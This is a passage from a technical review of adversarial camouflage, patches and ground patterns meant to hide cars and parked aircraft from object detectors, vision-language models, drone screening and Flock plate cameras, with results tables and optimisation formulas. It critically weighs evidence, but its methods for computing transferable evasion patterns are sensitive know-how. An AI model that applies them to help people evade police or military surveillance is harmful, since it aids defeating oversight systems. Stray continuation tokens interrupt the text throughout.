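For *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, researchers projected camouflaged images onto 3D-printed cars instead of using ink, and photographed them with a phone close to the projector's line of sight. The detector missed every car, but the researchers did not calculate average precision because, with so few samples, a single detection could have changed it substantially. Projection also avoids the problems of stretching and fitting a printed pattern, and the image has to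 look right from only one position.

### Tests on full-size cars

Few researchers have put a pattern on a full-size car and photographed it from the ground. Full-size tests filmed from above differ because the footage shows mostly the roof. Two ground-level tests with published detection rates appeared seven years apart.

*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) describes a test of camouflage patterns on a champagne-coloured Volvo XC60 and a white Volkswagen Tiguan. The researchers left the windows, lights and tyres uncovered so that the cars could be driven safely. They took 120 photographs in five places, from 8 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. The detector recognised the plain cars every time. It correctly labelled the patterned cars in 29 of the 120 photographs (24%) and 120 of 453 video frames (26%).

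These are large effects, but the test measured only whether the detector gave the right label. In the published examples, the detector still finds the cars but labels them as birds. The tested angles also cover only a quarter of a full circle.

The researchers tested ordinary patterns on people but not on the cars. With patterns taken from natural images, the detector recognised a standing volunteer in 98% of photographs, compared with 17% for eight computed patterns. This suggests that the computed colours mattered, although the result may not hold for cars. When volunteers walked towards the camera, the detector recognised them in 15% to 34% of frames, depending on the scene. Darkness and motion blur both weakened the effect, and a passing car would encounter both.

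In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (October 2026), Lyu, Zhou and colleagues reported testing their camouflage pattern, BEVCA, on a full-size Audi. The pattern targets self-driving software that merges images from several cameras into one overhead map of the surroundings and locates vehicles on that map. To compute it, they compared a program's internal map of a simulated scene with and without the car, then adjusted the pattern's colours to reduce the difference around the car's position.

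For the physical test, the researchers built a rig with six cameras and collected 150 samples of the Audi in each of three finishes: normal paint, BEVCA and an older pattern called CNCA. CNCA was designed against ordinary detectors, and *CNCA* (2024) reports testing it on 1:12 scale models. The table shows how often a program that had found the normally painted car failed to find the patterned one.

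| Program | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used to compute BEVCA) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

BEVCA succeeded about half the time, including against programs that were not used to compute it. In some of those successes, the program may have detected the car but drawn the box in the wrong place, because a detection again counted only with an overlap of at least one half.

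CNCA was designed to attack a different kind of program, but it still achieved between 60% and 83% of BEVCA's success rate. The attack may have transferred, or any vivid print covering the whole car body might do as well. Lyu and colleagues didn't test an ordinary vivid wrap, so their results can't separate these explanations.

It is also hard to judge how much of the difference between the patterns is due to chance. With samples of 150, the seven-point gap in the last row could easily arise by chance. However, the percentages cannot be simple shares of those samples, because no whole number out of 150 or fewer gives 42.80%, the figure for CNCA against BEVDet-R50. Lyu and colleagues name lighting and the distortion of the printed pattern on the bodywork as causes of the gap between simulation and reality, but leave measuring both to future work.

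### The wrapped Toyota and the Flock camera

The most widely reported test of 2026 came from outside academic research. In August, Bill Swearingen, founder of the security firm SIXCYBER, presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. The YouTube channel Donut Media had helped wrap the car in a pattern from Swearingen's project noRecognition, which generates patterns against software like Flock's. Flock sells American police departments cameras that photograph passing vehicles and check their number plates against databases.

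Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that Swearingen drove the Yaris past a live Flock camera, which recorded the car while its detection software logged nothing. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective." At the time, the public had only Swearingen's word for the result. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) pointed out that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

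Swearingen also cited about 31 million earlier tests, which were digital, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). A program generates a pattern, runs detection software on it and alters the pattern if the software still finds the object. Swearingen says the resulting patterns beat all 11 open-source detectors in the tests. But Swearingen also told Fast Company that beating a single model was a solved problem and that the search for one pattern that works against many was still going on. The claim about 11 detectors may therefore mean only that each one was beaten by at least one pattern.

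Those detectors are also not equivalent to a Flock camera. TechSpot says they include software used in systems associated with Flock. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) infers from the digital results that the patterns can fool Flock's cameras, but notes that the project explains little of its technique. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns offline so that manufacturers cannot train their software on them, a reasonable precaution that also prevents outsiders from checking the patterns.

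The video appeared in September and weakened the original claim. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence when the Yaris had no wrap. With the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also wrapped the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

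Only the confidence reading and the three outcomes were observed. The rest is assertion, including the 75% trigger threshold, which came from Swearingen. Carscoops says the body wrap failed because Flock's cameras also use the wheels and the car's heat signature, but it offers no evidence. Its report doesn't include the number of runs, an overall detection rate or a response from Flock.

A simpler explanation is that the camera's software relies partly on the windows. If so, plain black vinyl over the glass might have worked as well as the computed pattern. The team would need a run with plain vinyl to rule this out. The number of runs also matters, because a single run without a detection is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a camera that detects the wrapped car up to 95% of the time.

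The noRecognition wrap leaves the car's plate uncovered, because covering it is illegal. Swearingen says the camera saves a photograph only if it detects a vehicle with enough confidence, so an undetected car's plate would go unread. But the camera films the car as it passes and may need only one good frame. In the 2019 test, the detector still recognised the patterned cars in 26% of video frames. If the frames were independent, ten of them would give a 95% probability of at least one detection. The true probability would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike.

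The journalist Benn Jordan has taken the opposite approach, with a clear sticker that leaves the plate readable to people but confuses the software that reads it. The camera would still detect the car. According to Carscoops, Flock says its system can also identify vehicles by make, model, colour, damage, roof racks and decals. Jalopnik's *Flock's 80,000 AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras Can Find Your Car* reports that the system can find a car without a plate. If the wrap fails even once, anyone searching the records has an unusually distinctive car to look for.

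### What would count as adequate evidence

A better test would use three identical cars, one in ordinary paint, one in an ordinary vivid wrap and one in the adversarial wrap. If the adversarial wrap covers the windows, the ordinary wrap must cover them too. The cars would pass the same camera within minutes of each other, in the same lane and at the same speed, so changes in light and traffic affect all three equally.

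Suppose the camera detects the car on 48 of 50 passes in ordinary paint, 40 in the vivid wrap and 20 in the adversarial wrap. Compared with paint alone, the adversarial pattern appears to prevent 28 detections. But the vivid wrap, whose pattern was not computed, prevents 8, so computing the pattern accounts for only the other 20.

The testers would repeat this at several distances, from the front, side and rear, by day and by night. For each condition they would publish the number of passes, the number of vehicle detections and the number of plates read correctly, along with the software version and the confidence threshold. About 100 passes per condition would estimate the detection rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. Even if 30 passes produced no detections, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. The testers should choose the number of passes in advance so that nobody can stop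 after a lucky run. They should also repeat the test with a second print fitted to another car.

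## Do they work against detectors they were not designed for?

Bill Swearingen's team had no copy of the software inside the Flock camera, and most people who paint a vehicle won't have the detector's software either. Armies keep their detectors' parameters secret. A camera company can replace its software overnight, while a wrap may stay on a car for years. White-box results therefore show roughly the best a pattern can do, and its practical value depends mostly on whether it transfers to other detectors. So noRecognition's claim about 11 open-source detectors matters less than whether any one of its patterns works on a detector outside that list.

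### Why patterns transfer, and why they often don't

Most of the detectors in this research were trained on the same public collection of labelled photographs, COCO, so they tend to respond to similar shapes and edges. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment suggesting that attacks transfer better between detectors whose training data overlap more.

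*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* measures the likeness of two detectors by comparing their slopes, *g*, for the same texture in the same image:

similarity = (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (|*g*₁| × |*g*₂|)

A similarity of 1 means that the same colour changes lower both losses, and −1 means that any change that lowers one loss raises the other. When the computer takes a small step against the slopes of detector 1, the loss on detector 2 changes by −step size × (*g*₁ · *g*₂). For example, if a texture has two colour values and the designer's detector has slopes (3, 1), a step of 0.1 lowers that detector's loss by 1. The same step lowers the loss by 0.6 on a detector with slopes (1, 3), where the similarity is 0.6, and leaves it unchanged on a detector with slopes (−1, 3), where the similarity is 0.

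A detector's design does not reliably predict this similarity. Swin-T is a transformer, a design that splits an image into tiles and relates them to one another. In the same paper's tests, a pattern computed on Swin-T transferred to convolutional detectors better than one computed on YOLOv3, which is itself convolutional. The paper attributes this to Swin-T's slopes being more like those of the convolutional detectors.

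A patch may not transfer between detectors even when they were trained on the same data. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) reports that car patches computed on YOLOv2 succeeded only 10% to 14% of the time on YOLOv3 and failed to transfer to Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, although all four detectors were trained on COCO. The YOLOv3 figure is an average across viewing angles, and the patches worked very well from one range of angles but badly from the side of the car.

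Patches can also transfer between two detectors in only one direction. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), which dealt mainly with hiding people, patches trained on YOLO worked against Faster R-CNN, but patches trained on Faster R-CNN did little against YOLO. The similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain transfer.

### Patterns computed on YOLOv3

The largest recent comparison for whole cars is in the R-PGA paper. Lou and colleagues computed their pattern on YOLOv3 and tested it in the CARLA simulator on that detector and five others. They used six weather conditions, four distances from 5 to 20 metres, ten camera pitches from level to straight down, and 18 directions around the car, for a total of 4,320 images per method. The table gives AP@0.5.

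| Detector | Unpainted car | R-PGA pattern |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used to compute the pattern) | 0.525 | 0.023 |
| YOLOX | 0.740 | 0.033 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.571 | 0.022 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.627 | 0.057 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.588 | 0.021 |
| PVT | 0.731 | 0.252 |
| Average | 0.630 | 0.068 |

The paper gives 0.613 as the unpainted average, but its six scores average 0.630. The pattern transferred least well to PVT, which is built on a transformer. But Deformable DETR also uses a transformer, and it detected almost nothing when the pattern was applied.

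The pattern unexpectedly did slightly better on Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR than on the detector it was made for. The results for FCA, the 2021 pattern, suggest a reason. In these images FCA lowered the score of YOLOv3, its own target, only from 0.525 to 0.498, but lowered Faster R-CNN's from 0.571 to 0.351. Since FCA barely worked on its own target, the larger drop probably came from the unusual paint itself rather than from anything designed to fool YOLOv3. Lou and colleagues did not test a random pattern, which could have checked this.

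In 2023, Suryanto and colleagues optimised the ACTIVE texture on YOLOv3 and tested it in simulation on cars, scenes and detectors not used in the optimisation. For comparison, they also tested a random texture and a simple camouflage pattern. The figures are again AP@0.5.

| Detector | Unpainted | Random | Simple camouflage | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used to compute ACTIVE) | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
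| YOLOv7 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| PVT | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

ACTIVE beat both controls on every detector, so something in the computed colours transfers. But the random texture produced about half of ACTIVE's effect on Deformable DETR, and simple camouflage produced about 45% of its effect on YOLOv7. Without the controls, much of ACTIVE's effect on these two detectors would have been mistaken for transfer.

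A scale-model test showed a wider gap between YOLOv3, the detector the texture was designed to fool, and other detectors. Suryanto and colleagues wrapped the texture around a 1:10-scale 3D-printed Tesla. YOLOv3's score was 0.91 for a plain model and 0.09 for the wrapped one. YOLOX fell from 0.96 to 0.40 and YOLOv7 from 0.95 to 0.49. Two lighter detectors, MobileNetV2 and EfficientDet-D2, both fell to 0.26. The test did not include a random texture for comparison.

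Lou and colleagues also tried R-PGA on two larger pretrained detectors, DINO and GLIP, both from about 2022. GLIP learned from captions as well as boxes and searches for objects that the user names in words. DINO's score fell only from 0.899 to 0.742, and GLIP's from 0.939 to 0.675. DINO therefore kept 83% of its original score and GLIP 72%, compared with 4% for YOLOv3, so Lou and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as compromising the most advanced vision systems.

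YOLOv3 was already weak on plain cars in these images, so lowering its score from 0.525 to almost nothing is easier than hiding a car from a detector that rarely misses one.

The paper's two tables also give different scores for several older methods, and the YOLOv3 scores for ACTIVE and DTA are swapped between them. In the main table, ACTIVE is ahead, at 0.193 to DTA's 0.346. That table is probably correct, because ACTIVE is also ahead there on the other five detectors. If so, the simulation ranked the two methods in the same order as the toy-car test, and they are no longer an example of a misleading simulation result.

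### Computing a pattern on several detectors at once

A designer who doesn't know which detector the pattern will face can compute it on several detectors together, hoping that a pattern that fools all of them will also fool the unknown one. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xue and Li, 2026) takes this approach with patches and reports better transfer than earlier attacks in both digital and real-world tests.

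The simplest way to make a patch against several detectors is to add up their losses and follow the combined slopes downward. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, patches made on a group of detectors did worse than patches made on YOLO alone. One cause is that a detector with steep slopes can outweigh the rest. If one detector has slopes (1, 0) and another has (−5, 5), their average is (−2, 2.5). Moving against that average with a step size of 0.1 lowers the second detector's loss by 2.25 but raises the first's by 0.2, which makes the car easier for the first detector to find.

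*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* deals with this by adjusting the slopes before combining them. It divides the texture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, because two detectors may conflict over the doors and agree about the roof. Within each block it places the detectors' slopes side by side in a matrix *G* and calculates:

*M* = *G*ᵀ*G*

adjusted slopes = *G* × √λ × *M*^(−1/2)

Here λ is the average of *M*'s eigenvalues, which measure the strength of the slopes along independent directions. The adjusted slopes are all the same length and perpendicular to one another. In the example, they become about (3.9, 3.2) and (−3.2, 3.9). With equal weights, the same step now lowers the second detector's loss by 1.6 and the first's by about 0.03, whereas before the adjustment it raised the first's. The method then gives extra weight to the detectors the pattern fools least.

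The loss function lowers the detector's final scores, and it also has an added term that weakens and flattens the values in the detector's inner layers over the area of the car. The reasoning is that different detectors' inner layers have more in common than their final outputs. Without this term, the success rate in simulation fell from 82% to 69% on unseen convolutional detectors and from 80% to 65% on unseen transformers.

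The choice of detectors mattered more than the number. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which have similar designs, worked much worse as a pair than two dissimilar detectors. Performance rose as the group grew from two to four, but a fifth detector added almost nothing because the other four already provided similar gradients. The final group was YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet.

On the 1:18 model car, the printed pattern succeeded 66% of the time against those four detectors, 73% against other convolutional detectors and 71% against other transformers. The higher rates don't mean that the pattern works better on unseen detectors, because the four were chosen to be unlike one another and some may be harder to fool. The other detectors weren't entirely unseen either, since the researchers had measured the slopes of every candidate before choosing the four. They included Swin-S, which is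 closely related to Swin-T, whereas a secret military detector could be much less similar to the four.

### Searching by repeated queries

A designer who can submit images to the target detector and read its scores doesn't need its internal parameters. A program changes the pattern, submits the image again and keeps the change if the score falls. noRecognition uses this general kind of search, with open-source detectors in place of the target.

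The difficulty is that estimating the slopes can take many queries. A program that altered each of the 12,288 colour values in a tile like ACTIVE's in turn would need 12,289 queries, including one for the unaltered tile, to take a single step of gradient descent for a single view. Practical methods therefore search among far fewer possibilities.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents one such method, PatchBandit, which uses only the scores that the target detector returns. It strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and had a substantial effect on the transformer-based YOLOS. In a small trial with printed patches, one patch changed a detector's top result from a bicycle at 0.95 confidence to a motorbike at 0.36, which would be hidden from an operator using a threshold of 0.5.

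Querying a detector is much more practical for some targets than others. Anyone who can buy a commercial detector can test patterns on it in private for as long as they like. But a designer can't see the scores from a hostile drone, and a driver can't see the output of a roadside camera. In those cases, the designer has to run the search on a substitute detector and rely on the pattern transferring to the real one.

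### Current detectors and vision-language models

Bayer and colleagues provided a useful baseline in 2024. They computed ten patches on each of 28 real-time detectors, pasted all 280 onto photographs of people, and tested every detector on the results. Patches from larger models generally transferred better than patches from smaller models of the same family. YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 produced the best patches, and their larger versions also resisted other families' patches well. Patches made on YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR transferred poorly. However, most other families' patches worked better on YOLO-NAS than its own did, so its own were probably poorly optimised to begin with.

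The clearest evidence for newer YOLO versions comes from *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which tests clothing on computer-generated people. The patterns consist of straight-edged cells in fixed camouflage colours, and the optimisation adjusts only the cells' positions. The researchers optimised the patterns on YOLOv10 and tested them on versions 9 to 12. Average precision, here averaged over stricter overlap requirements as well, fell by a mean of 0.37. The drop was 0.51 on a small YOLOv10 but only 0.18 on YOLOv9e. These drops are measured against unoptimised patterns in the same colours, so the unusual clothes alone do not explain them. This is good evidence of transfer within the YOLO family, though only in digital images of people.

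Transfer looks much weaker for patches that were not optimised for detection. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested such patches in COCO photographs. YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 lost only 3 to 4 points of mean average precision, from baselines of 37 to 52, and some of that loss may be due to the patches covering objects.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (October 2026) tested eleven current models. Three were ordinary detectors, three were open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever the user names, and five were small vision-language models, which answer written requests about an image and can give a box's coordinates. They used full access to each model's parameters to compute a separate patch for it, then pasted the patch onto people in the images. They counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey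 square, so a patch could not succeed merely by covering the body.

The patches defeated YOLO11 in 78% of those images, YOLO26 in 65% and RT-DETRv2 in 62%. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, failed in 55% or 64% depending on its size, while YOLO-World, also open-vocabulary, failed in only 18%. The vision-language models failed in 9% to 58%. These attacks were all white-box, so they show that current models are still vulnerable, but not whether a patch made for one model would work on another.

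The effect of a patch depended heavily on the format of the vision-language model's answer. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin a box with a special marker, and a patch that suppresses the marker removes the box. Qwen3-VL outputs the coordinates as ordinary text and always gave a box, though often in the wrong place. Liang, Luo and Yuan consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, since a robot may act on it. A misplaced box is probably less useful to someone hiding a vehicle, because it can still draw an analyst's attention to the image.

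The wording of the request also mattered. The patch for MiniCPM-V defeated it in 9% of images with the original request and 43% with a rephrased one, while the success rate of the patch for InternVL3 fell from 58% to 28%. A pattern would need to work across different phrasings by the operator as well as across models. Some attacks work against multimodal language models without access to them, at least in digital images, including the scene-matched vehicles in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*.

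Liang, Luo and Yuan's test images included 41 photographs of people in shirts whose patterns other researchers had designed to fool older detectors. All six current detectors found every wearer, and the vision-language models found between 95% and 100% of them. The eleven models tested did not include the older detectors, so the results don't show how well the shirts once worked. Liang, Luo and Yuan still treated the shirts as ordinary clothing for the rest of the study.

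Someone who has the parameters of a current detector can probably still compute a pattern that defeats it, as researchers did in white-box tests on YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. A pattern computed on YOLOv3 is much less likely to defeat a current detector, given how well DINO and GLIP held up in simulation and YOLOv7 on the printed Tesla. The full-size BEVCA test is more encouraging for camouflage designers, although the other detectors its pattern fooled were of the same general kind as its original target.

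## Can a patch hide a vehicle or an aircraft from above?

Flat patches work badly against a camera that circles a car at street level, but they are better suited to one directly overhead, because a single pattern on the car's roof, or on the wings and fuselage of a parked aircraft, stays in view from above. But a car fills only a small part of an overhead photograph, so much of the pattern's detail may be too fine for the camera to record.

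### Patches on parked aircraft

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, a Dutch-led team (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) tested patches on images of aircraft. Their starting point was that military drones collect more footage than people can inspect, so a detector is likely to screen it first and pass only what it finds to an operator. A camouflage net big enough for an aircraft takes time to put up and can still leave a recognisable outline. A small patch might be enough if it stops the detector from reporting the aircraft.

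The team applied Thys and colleagues' method to a copy of YOLOv2 trained on DOTA, a public collection of about 2,800 overhead images from Google Earth and satellites. They cut the images into tiles, computed the patches on 2,200 tiles that showed aircraft and tested them on 850 others. An aircraft in an overhead image can point in any direction, so they rotated the patch through a full circle during training. The finished patches consist mostly of ring-like patterns.

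Each patch was scaled to the box around the aircraft. The large patch was a fifth of the box's width and height, and the small patch was a tenth. The small patch would be 4 by 3.6 metres on an airliner with a 40 by 36 metre box, and 1.5 by 1 metre on a fighter with a 15 by 10 metre box.

For comparison, the team also pasted on patches of random noise. The table gives the detector's average precision. Without a patch it is 1 by definition, because they treated the detector's detections in the original images as the correct answers.

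| Patch | Share of the box's area | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 0.523 | 0.056 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 0.940 | 0.378 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 0.990 | 0.833 |

The large patch hid almost everything, but a noise patch of the same size had about half the effect. The small patch is better evidence that the computed pattern matters, because noise of that size did very little. Splitting the small patch into two smaller ones did not help, and penalising vivid colours made the patch much less effective.

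The size used in training also mattered. When the team shrank the large patch to the size of the small one after training, it lowered average precision by 0.24 compared with noise. The patch trained at the small size lowered it by 0.56. A patch trained for one ratio of patch to aircraft size may therefore work poorly at another.

Adhikari and colleagues called the patches a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage and expected a printed patch to have a similar effect, but they had not printed one and had tested only one detector.

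### Paper patches on real cars

Du, Chen and colleagues in Adelaide printed their patches for *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They trained YOLOv3 on 20,306 overhead images of cars. They filmed one site, a side street, from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and the other, a car park with about 400 spaces, from a drone at 60 metres. They had photographed both sites beforehand and computed separate patches for each with full access to the detector, advantages an attacker would rarely have.

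The roof patch was 200 by 160 pixels and was printed at 1189 by 841 mm, the size of an A0 poster. The print is about 13% longer relative to its width than the digital patch, so the team must have cropped the pattern, stretched it or left a margin. The other design left the car untouched and used three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres by 20 cm. They enclosed the car on three sides, so a driver could park between them.

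The loss combined the highest objectness score in the image, unprintability and roughness, the same three terms that Thys and colleagues had used. Simulating weather during training made the patches less effective, so the team printed patches trained without it.

In digital tests on the street, the computed roof patch cut the cars' objectness scores by an average of 71%, compared with 29% for a random pattern in the same position. The strips cut them by 81%, compared with 22% for random strips. In the car park, the roof patch cut the scores by 88% and a random one by 51%. The cars there were parked too close together for the strips.

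For the physical test, the team printed the patterns on coated paper and used a grey, a white and a blue car. They collected 5,783 video frames with the patterns in place and 1,568 without. The table gives each car's average objectness score with the pattern, divided by its average score without it.

| Site and pattern | Grey | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof patch, car moving | 0.343 | 0.286 | – |
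| Street, roof patch, parked in sun | 0.251 | 0.285 | – |
| Street, roof patch, parked in shade | 0.255 | 0.197 | – |
| Street, ground strips, parked in sun | 0.429 | 0.748 | – |
| Car park, roof patch, parked in sun | 0.509 | 0.746 | – |
| Car park, roof patch, parked in shade | – | – | 0.208 |

The roof patches left between 20% and 75% of the original detection score. If a car scores 0.90 without a pattern, the best ratio, 0.197, would lower its score to 0.18, below any usual detection threshold. The worst roof result, 0.746, would lower it to 0.67, which still counts as a detection at a threshold of 0.5. Hiding the car at that threshold requires a ratio below about 0.56, which eight of the nine roof results achieve. However, these ratios are averages over many frames. The grey car in the car park would average 0.46, so it could easily score above 0.5 in a large share of the frames.

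The effect on the white car varied widely between the two sites. Parked in the sun, the car kept 29% of its score on the street and 75% in the car park. The camera height, the patch and the surroundings all differed between them, so the test can't show which difference was responsible.

Du and colleagues didn't print a random pattern, so their physical test has no control. Their digital tests of random patches offer a rough substitute. On the street, a random digital roof patch left about 71% of the score, and all six printed roof patches lowered it far more. In the car park, a random digital patch left about 49%. The printed patch on the grey car did no better, and the one on the white car did worse. Only the blue car's result clearly supports the computed pattern there, and its score was visibly lower than the others' before it carried a patch.

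The ground strips worked best in the digital tests but worst in the street tests. On the white car they left 75% of the score, about as much as random strips had left in the digital tests. This result rests on only two measurements, both of parked cars in sunlight, but it has a plausible explanation. Woo and Lee point out that software places the strips exactly, while real strips may lie slightly out of position or partly out of sight. A roof patch, by contrast, moves with the car. The strips were also only 20 cm wide, so the camera recorded less detail across them than across a roof patch more than four times as wide.

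### How much of the effect comes from the computed pattern?

In 2026 Woo and Lee repeated the digital experiment on the street images and added a third layout, with one strip on each side of the car. They also measured mean average precision for every control, and it was 0.562 with no patch.

| Layout | Random pattern | Computed pattern | Share of the drop that a random pattern produced |
|---|---|---|---|
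| Roof patch | 0.200 | 0.060 | 72% |
| Three strips | 0.273 | 0.075 | 59% |
| Two side strips | 0.397 | 0.109 | 37% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the drop comes mainly from the computed patterns rather than from covering part of the car. The roof patch results in this table suggest the opposite. The objectness scores fit their conclusion better, since the random roof patch cut them by 29% and the computed one by 73%.

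Surprisingly, random strips halved mean average precision even though they lay on the ground and left the car in full view. The detector may sometimes have labelled a strip as a car, and a false alarm with a high score lowers average precision even if the detector still finds every car.

The roughness penalty mattered here, although Bagley and colleagues had found its effect negligible in digital tests on people. Without it, the three strips cut the objectness score by 33%. With a weight of 1 they cut it by 81%, and with a weight of 40, which reduced the pattern to nearly a single colour, they cut it by 47%. Fine speckle may average out when the software shrinks a strip considerably to fit it into an overhead image.

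Woo and Lee credit their physical results to the earlier Adelaide study by Du and colleagues. Woo and Lee's text describes printing the patches and filming three cars, but all eleven of their ratios are identical to the Adelaide ones. Their totals of 5,225 and 2,126 frames also equal the sums of the Adelaide counts for the two sites. The two papers therefore report a single field trial.

By contrast, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found their printed patches entirely ineffective in a separate full-size trial. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, they filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres).

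Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) used the most careful controls, in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, and their result is also discouraging. They computed roof decals in a simulator, using only colours they had measured on a real printer, and compared each decal with a control of the same size. The computed decals raised the failure rate of each of the four detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control. Most of the decals' apparent success came from having any object on the roof. A test with printed decals detected no effect either, but it was too small to rule out one as large as the simulation had predicted.

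### Patches that adapt to the aircraft's size

A patch computed for an airliner will be too large for a fighter, and one small enough for the fighter may do nothing for the airliner. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, present a method called AP-PA that keeps the patch in proportion during training:

side of the patch = √(*r* × width of the aircraft's box × height of the box)

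The ratio *r* is the share of the box's area that the patch covers. If *r* is 0.04, an aircraft whose box is 100 by 90 pixels gets a patch 19 pixels wide, and one whose box is 30 by 27 pixels gets a patch 6 pixels wide. In a second version, the patch lies on the ground beside the aircraft, at a distance that also depends on the aircraft's size. The pattern is the same for every aircraft, but the user has to print it in different sizes.

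AP-PA also changes the loss. Thys and colleagues, and the Adelaide team after them, lowered only the highest objectness score in each image. If an image shows 20 aircraft, only one of them affects how the colours change at each step. AP-PA lowers the average score of all the objects detected in the image, so every aircraft that the detector still finds contributes. Lian and colleagues report that the pattern settles much sooner. On Faster R-CNN, AP-PA reduced average precision to 0.329, compared with 0.469 for the older method, but on the smallest YOLOv5 it was the weaker attack, with average precision at 0.839 compared with 0.772.

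They tested the patches digitally on ten detectors. The table gives average precision for six of them, each tested with the patch computed on that detector. As in the Dutch-led study, the score without a patch is 1 by definition.

| Detector | Noise on the aircraft | AP-PA on the aircraft | AP-PA beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.942 | 0.063 | 0.207 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.951 | 0.592 | 0.645 |
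| YOLOv5x | 0.966 | 0.739 | 0.627 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.814 | 0.329 | 0.303 |
| SSD | 0.757 | 0.251 | 0.446 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.891 | 0.736 | 0.579 |

YOLOv2, the only detector in the Dutch-led study, was by far the easiest of the ten detectors to fool with a patch on the aircraft. The patch computed on YOLOv2 also transferred poorly, with Swin Transformer still scoring 0.860 and Faster R-CNN 0.689. The 2020 results are therefore weak evidence that patches would fool other detectors, even if the attacker had full access to their parameters.

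Patches beside the aircraft worked better than patches on it against seven of the ten detectors. Placing them there would also be convenient, because nobody would have to touch the aircraft. The team ran no control test with noise patches beside the aircraft, reasoning that a patch on the ground doesn't cover the aircraft, but Woo and Lee's results with random strips show that such a control is worthwhile.

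The physical tests in this first paper were limited. The team photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs into an existing aerial image, which tests the effects of printing and photographing a patch but not of placing it in a real scene. They also filmed model aircraft from several angles and distances, but they show the results in pictures and give no detection rates.

### Patterned ground around an aircraft

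The next year, the same group reported fuller physical results and a different design in *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The aircraft stands unpainted in the middle of a large patterned square on the ground. To make the pattern, they photographed a model aircraft on a black backdrop, extracted its outline with software, and optimised only the pixels outside the outline.

The researchers pasted the whole square, including its pictured aircraft, next to each real aircraft in the training images. They didn't fit the pattern around the real aircraft because its shape wouldn't match the outline exactly. The loss was the average objectness score of everything the detector found, plus 1.5 times the roughness, so the pattern had to hide both the pictured aircraft and the real one.

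The physical test used 20 detectors and 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale. The researchers recorded each detector's average confidence over the 18 aircraft and counted any score below 0.2 as zero. They also printed the AP-PA patches and tested them on the same model aircraft. The table again shows results for patterns computed on the same detector they were tested against.

| Detector | No pattern | AP-PA on the aircraft | AP-PA beside the aircraft | CBA ground |
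|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.022 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.862 | 0.038 | 0.771 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.933 | 0.839 | 0.743 | 0.126 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.438 |

The small patches beside the aircraft looked promising in digital tests but did very little once printed, lowering Faster R-CNN's average confidence only from 0.996 to 0.968. The Adelaide strips also lost much of their effect in the physical test, so two groups have now found that small patterns next to the target work less well physically than digital tests suggest.

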